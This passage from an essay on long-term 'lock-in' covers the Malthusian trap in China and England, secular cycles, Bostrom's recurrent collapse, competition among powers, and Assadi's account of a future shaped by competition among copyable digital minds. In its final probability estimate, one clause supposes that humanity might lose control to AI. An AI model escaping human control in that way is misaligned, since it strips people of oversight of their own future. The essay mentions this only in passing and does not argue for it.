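China kept returning to the same form of government, but much else changed without reverting. A census in the year 2 CE counted just under 60 million people, and by 1850 the population was more than 400 million. Cities, trade and farming methods had also changed greatly. If the band includes population, China left it many centuries before imperial rule ended.

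In *The Pattern of the Chinese Past* (1973), the historian Mark Elvin argues that this growth didn't lead to an industrial revolution because China fell into a "high-level equilibrium trap". Suppose a village of 100 people needs 100 sacks of grain to live and harvests 150. Better seed and irrigation raise the harvest to 190 sacks, but the population grows to 180. The village is now larger and more skilled, but its surplus has fallen from 50 sacks to 10.

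Elvin thinks Chinese farmers eventually came close to the largest harvests anyone could get without modern science and industry. By then labour was cheap and materials were expensive, so merchants had little reason to invest in machines that saved labour. China had water-powered machines for spinning hemp by the early fourteenth century, but nobody went on to mechanise cotton. These conditions formed a trap that was hard to leave because people responded sensibly to them. In Elvin's view, contact with the industrial economies of the West finally broke the trap.

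Kenneth Pomeranz disputes a large part of this in *The Great Divergence* (2000). He argues that the Yangzi delta, China's richest region, was about as prosperous as England until well into the eighteenth century. In his account, both regions were running short of land, and England escaped the shortage largely because it had accessible coal and could draw on land in the Americas. If he is right, leaving the band depended on geography and conquest, and no one could have predicted from the two regions' earlier economic history which one would leave.

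People in China knew about the political cycle. *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, a novel several hundred years old, opens with the idea that a long-divided empire must unite and a long-united one must divide. But this knowledge would have led them to predict another dynasty after the Qing. In 1945, 33 years after the last emperor abdicated, the educator Huang Yanpei asked Mao Zedong how the Communists would avoid the old cycle of vigour and decay, and Mao answered that democracy would do it. Neither man assumed that the cycle had already ended.

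### Secular cycles

Peter Turchin and Sergey Nefedov propose a more general pattern in *Secular Cycles* (2009), where "secular" means lasting for centuries. They add politics to the Malthusian mechanism. As the population grows, wages fall and rents rise, so landowners prosper and become more numerous. Eventually they outnumber the available offices and estates and compete for them, the government runs out of money, and civil war breaks out. The population falls, many of the elite die or lose their rank, and another cycle can begin.

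They describe eight cycles in England, France, Rome and Russia. By their dating, the shortest lasted 160 years (Russia, 1460 to 1620) and the longest 335 (England, 1150 to 1485). Two consecutive cycles in one country together lasted between 460 and 635 years.

Critics can fairly object that eight cases are very few for a general law, especially when the longest cycle is twice as long as the shortest and historians choose the dividing lines afterwards. Another difficulty is that plague caused much of the movement in English population and wages, as Bouscasse and colleagues note. Domestic conditions don't determine when a plague arrives from abroad. Turchin and Nefedov can reply that crowded, badly fed people are more likely to die in an epidemic, but this would explain an epidemic's severity better than its timing.

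The irregular lengths also matter for lock-in, because someone 150 years into a cycle could not have known whether the crisis was ten years away or a hundred, let alone whether another cycle would follow. Turchin thinks a version of the mechanism still operates. In 2010 he predicted that political instability would grow in the United States and Western Europe over the next decade. Unrest did increase in the United States, but one correct prediction can't show that a centuries-long cycle is at work, since many people with other theories also expected trouble.

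England and China both eventually escaped their bounds, but they are closer to one observation than two, because industrialisation spread from Britain to the rest of the world. They are therefore weak evidence that such bounds always break. If Britain had not industrialised, both economies might have stayed within their bounds much longer.

### Collapse without end

Bostrom's recurrent collapse would be larger in scale than any of these cycles. He points out that all historical collapses have been local, so other societies survived and could carry on from where the failed ones had stopped. After a worldwide collapse, no other society could do so. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he classes an endless cycle of collapse and recovery as a form of "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. He puts a permanent plateau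 and a single collapse without recovery in the same class.

He also argues that such a cycle, like any range a society could leave, is less likely to hold over longer periods, because each round could end in extinction or a posthuman condition. He thinks a plateau might last somewhat longer, because a very stable government with great powers of surveillance could prevent social change, whereas a civilisation that keeps collapsing can't have such a government.

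A society might escape its bounds upward by settling other worlds. *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, a post by the forum writer Arepo, includes extinction and an interstellar stage among the states that a civilisation can reach. Each settlement may face its own dangers, but the risk that all collapse or die out at once might fall as their number grows.

Bostrom's reasoning is sound if nothing pushes civilisation back towards the middle of its range. Suppose that its level of development starts midway between two limits, each five points away, and moves up or down at random each century. If nothing pushes it back, these changes add up over time. If something does, the level moves halfway back to the middle each century before the next random change. The table shows the average time until the level passes one of the limits, for two typical sizes of change (the standard deviations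 of a normal distribution).

| | Typical change of 1 point | Typical change of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing pushes back | About 30 centuries | About 10 centuries |
| Half the distance disappears each century | About 70,000 centuries | About 40 centuries |

With small changes and a force that pushes the level back toward the middle, civilisation stays within the band for about seven million years on average. Bostrom's conclusion is still true, since an unusually large change will eventually carry civilisation past a limit, but it no longer gives much reason to expect this within any period that people plan for. If no change could exceed two points, the level would never get more than four points from the middle, and civilisation would stay within the band forever. Without the force, it would still leave eventually, however small the maximum change.

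However, the last column supports Bostrom. Doubling the size of the changes reduces the average wait from 70,000 centuries to 40 centuries. A mechanism that easily contains famines and ordinary wars might fail completely against engineered diseases or a sudden burst of invention. Advanced technology probably makes both upward and downward changes larger.

The force must also act on the right feature. In England, population growth pushed wages back for centuries, but nothing pushed productivity back, and once productivity began to grow steadily, it changed the level to which wages returned. Similarly, recurrent collapse would keep societies within bounds only if it destroyed knowledge as well as wealth. Bostrom finds it hard to imagine a plausible collapse that people would survive but never be able to rebuild from. If survivors keep some books, or can study the ruins, each civilisation may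 start with a little more knowledge than the last, until one knows enough to avoid the next collapse. Recovery could also get harder each time, because each civilisation uses up coal and metal ores that are easy to mine. A cycle could repeat forever only if these trends stopped or cancelled each other out.

### Competition among many powers

Competition might keep pushing societies back within bounds. A country that disarms alone risks conquest, and a firm that refuses to cut costs may lose its customers. Rivals punish departures from what works, even though no one is in charge. Some writers therefore speak of "multilateral lock-in", in which many powers hold one another in a pattern that none of them chose. The competition continues even if the leading power changes every century, as in the boom-and-bust society.

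European history offers evidence both for and against the idea that competition between states can be locked in. European states fought one another for centuries, and a ruler who neglected the army could lose a kingdom. But France and Germany, after fighting three major wars between 1870 and 1945, became partners in what is now the European Union. Perhaps competition usually develops into something else, and anyone who claims that it can be locked in needs to explain what would keep it going. It is easier to explain how a world dictatorship would last, since it could monitor its subjects and control succession.

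In western Europe, old enemies left a destructive pattern without one of them conquering the rest, but the case is less decisive than it looks. These states made peace under American protection and with a common rival in the Soviet Union, so competition declined within the region but also moved to a larger scale. Cooperation also did not spread to the whole continent, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed.

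Competition can also settle what people value while the competitors keep changing. In his Overcoming Bias post on value lock-in, Hanson complains that MacAskill confuses two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids any deviation. In the other, competition in a stable environment gradually makes the "fittest" values the most common, without anyone taking over. Hanson adds that even a power that ruled all of Earth's civilisation would probably meet alien competitors in about a billion years, so the first process would not last forever either.

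The second process resembles Karnofsky's third category, which falls between lock-in and dynamism. Nobody could predict which firms, states or species would exist in a million years, but their values might be predictable.

Competition doesn't have to favor bad values. Wealth helps in most contests, and so does attracting migrants, which usually requires a country to be pleasant for its own citizens too. But these advantages could disappear. For example, a state would have less to gain from attracting people if machines did all the work.

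### A future that nobody chooses

Assadi gives the fullest account of this possibility in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, though such a future might turn out well. The competition must come from uncoordinated actions that serve no common purpose, so markets or elections that a society sets up deliberately don't qualify on their own.

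His historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from each piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their communities grew larger and tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Yet early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. Nobody could have organised all of humanity to refuse the change, even if almost everyone had wanted to.

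Assadi describes two ways in which competition could shape the distant future. The first requires technology to stop advancing. Industrial societies transformed the farming societies that had displaced hunter-gatherers, because new inventions changed which practices gave an advantage. Without more major inventions, the same practices might stay advantageous indefinitely. The European example lacked this mechanism, since Europe's long rivalry ended during a period of very rapid technological change.

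In the second, competition changes the competitors' values. Suppose that digital minds do most of the world's work and can easily be copied and modified. Those that care most about their jobs win the most work and make the most copies, until few others remain. They might then agree to stop competing and choose their future together, but the values guiding that choice would come from the competition, so its effect would be permanent even though it had ended. Similarly, some settlers in space might use their resources only to spread further. If they outgrow everyone else, the universe may eventually belong to beings that want little except to reproduce.

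Many countries today keep practices that put them at a disadvantage, so this may seem remote from modern life. Assadi's example is that many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He gives two reasons why the present may be unusual. Technology changes so fast that competition has no time to eliminate practices that don't suit the technology. Most people also live well above subsistence, so they have resources to spend on things other than survival. If fixed resources can yield only so much wealth, growth in income per head must stop one day, and population growth could then bring people back to subsistence. On that view, England has left the Malthusian band only temporarily, during an unusually long boom.

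Nobody can yet rule out this forecast, but it depends on population growing again once people are rich. Birth rates have fallen in most rich countries, the opposite of what the Malthusian mechanism predicts. Assadi could answer that groups with a lasting preference for large families would slowly become a greater share of the population. Two centuries of modern growth is too short a period to show which effect will be stronger in the long run.

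Assadi identifies three conditions that might prevent an evolutionary future:

- a world government that could ban practices which are advantageous but unwanted;
- coordination between independent powers that is strong enough to do the same;
- such a large advantage for defence over attack that groups could safely ignore their rivals.

If at least one of these is necessary, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three will be absent. Suppose there is a 60% chance that no world government will form, a 50% chance that strong coordination will also be absent if none does, and a 50% chance that defence will have no large advantage if both are absent. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15%. If there is also a 20% chance that humanity first dies out or loses control to AI, the figure falls to 12%. To bring the 15% below 1%, each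 of the three probabilities would have to be about one in five. Assadi doesn't defend any particular estimate, but he argues that dismissing the possibility requires very confident beliefs about the future.

The calculation gives a minimum only if competition cannot end without one of the three conditions. But it might, for instance if one group's values happened to win and then satisfied nearly everyone. Nor does any of the three conditions guarantee a chosen future. A world government might break up after a million years, and its successors would then compete throughout the much longer time that Earth remains habitable.

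Some groups have coordinated without a central ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered places and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along by one place every day, so everybody got a turn at the best ones, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Assadi thinks better technology could help larger powers make similar agreements, by letting them prove what they intend or commit in advance. But it could equally help them deceive one another. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote code that looked legitimate but secretly passed fake warheads in an imaginary nuclear inspection. The winning program passed fakes containing only a tiny amount of nuclear material.

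The people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Distance might protect people in the far future too. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will have separated groups of galaxies so completely that no rival could cross from one to another. A group with unusual values could compete as hard as everyone else until it was safe, and only then start to live by those values. It would have to keep them throughout a very long delay.
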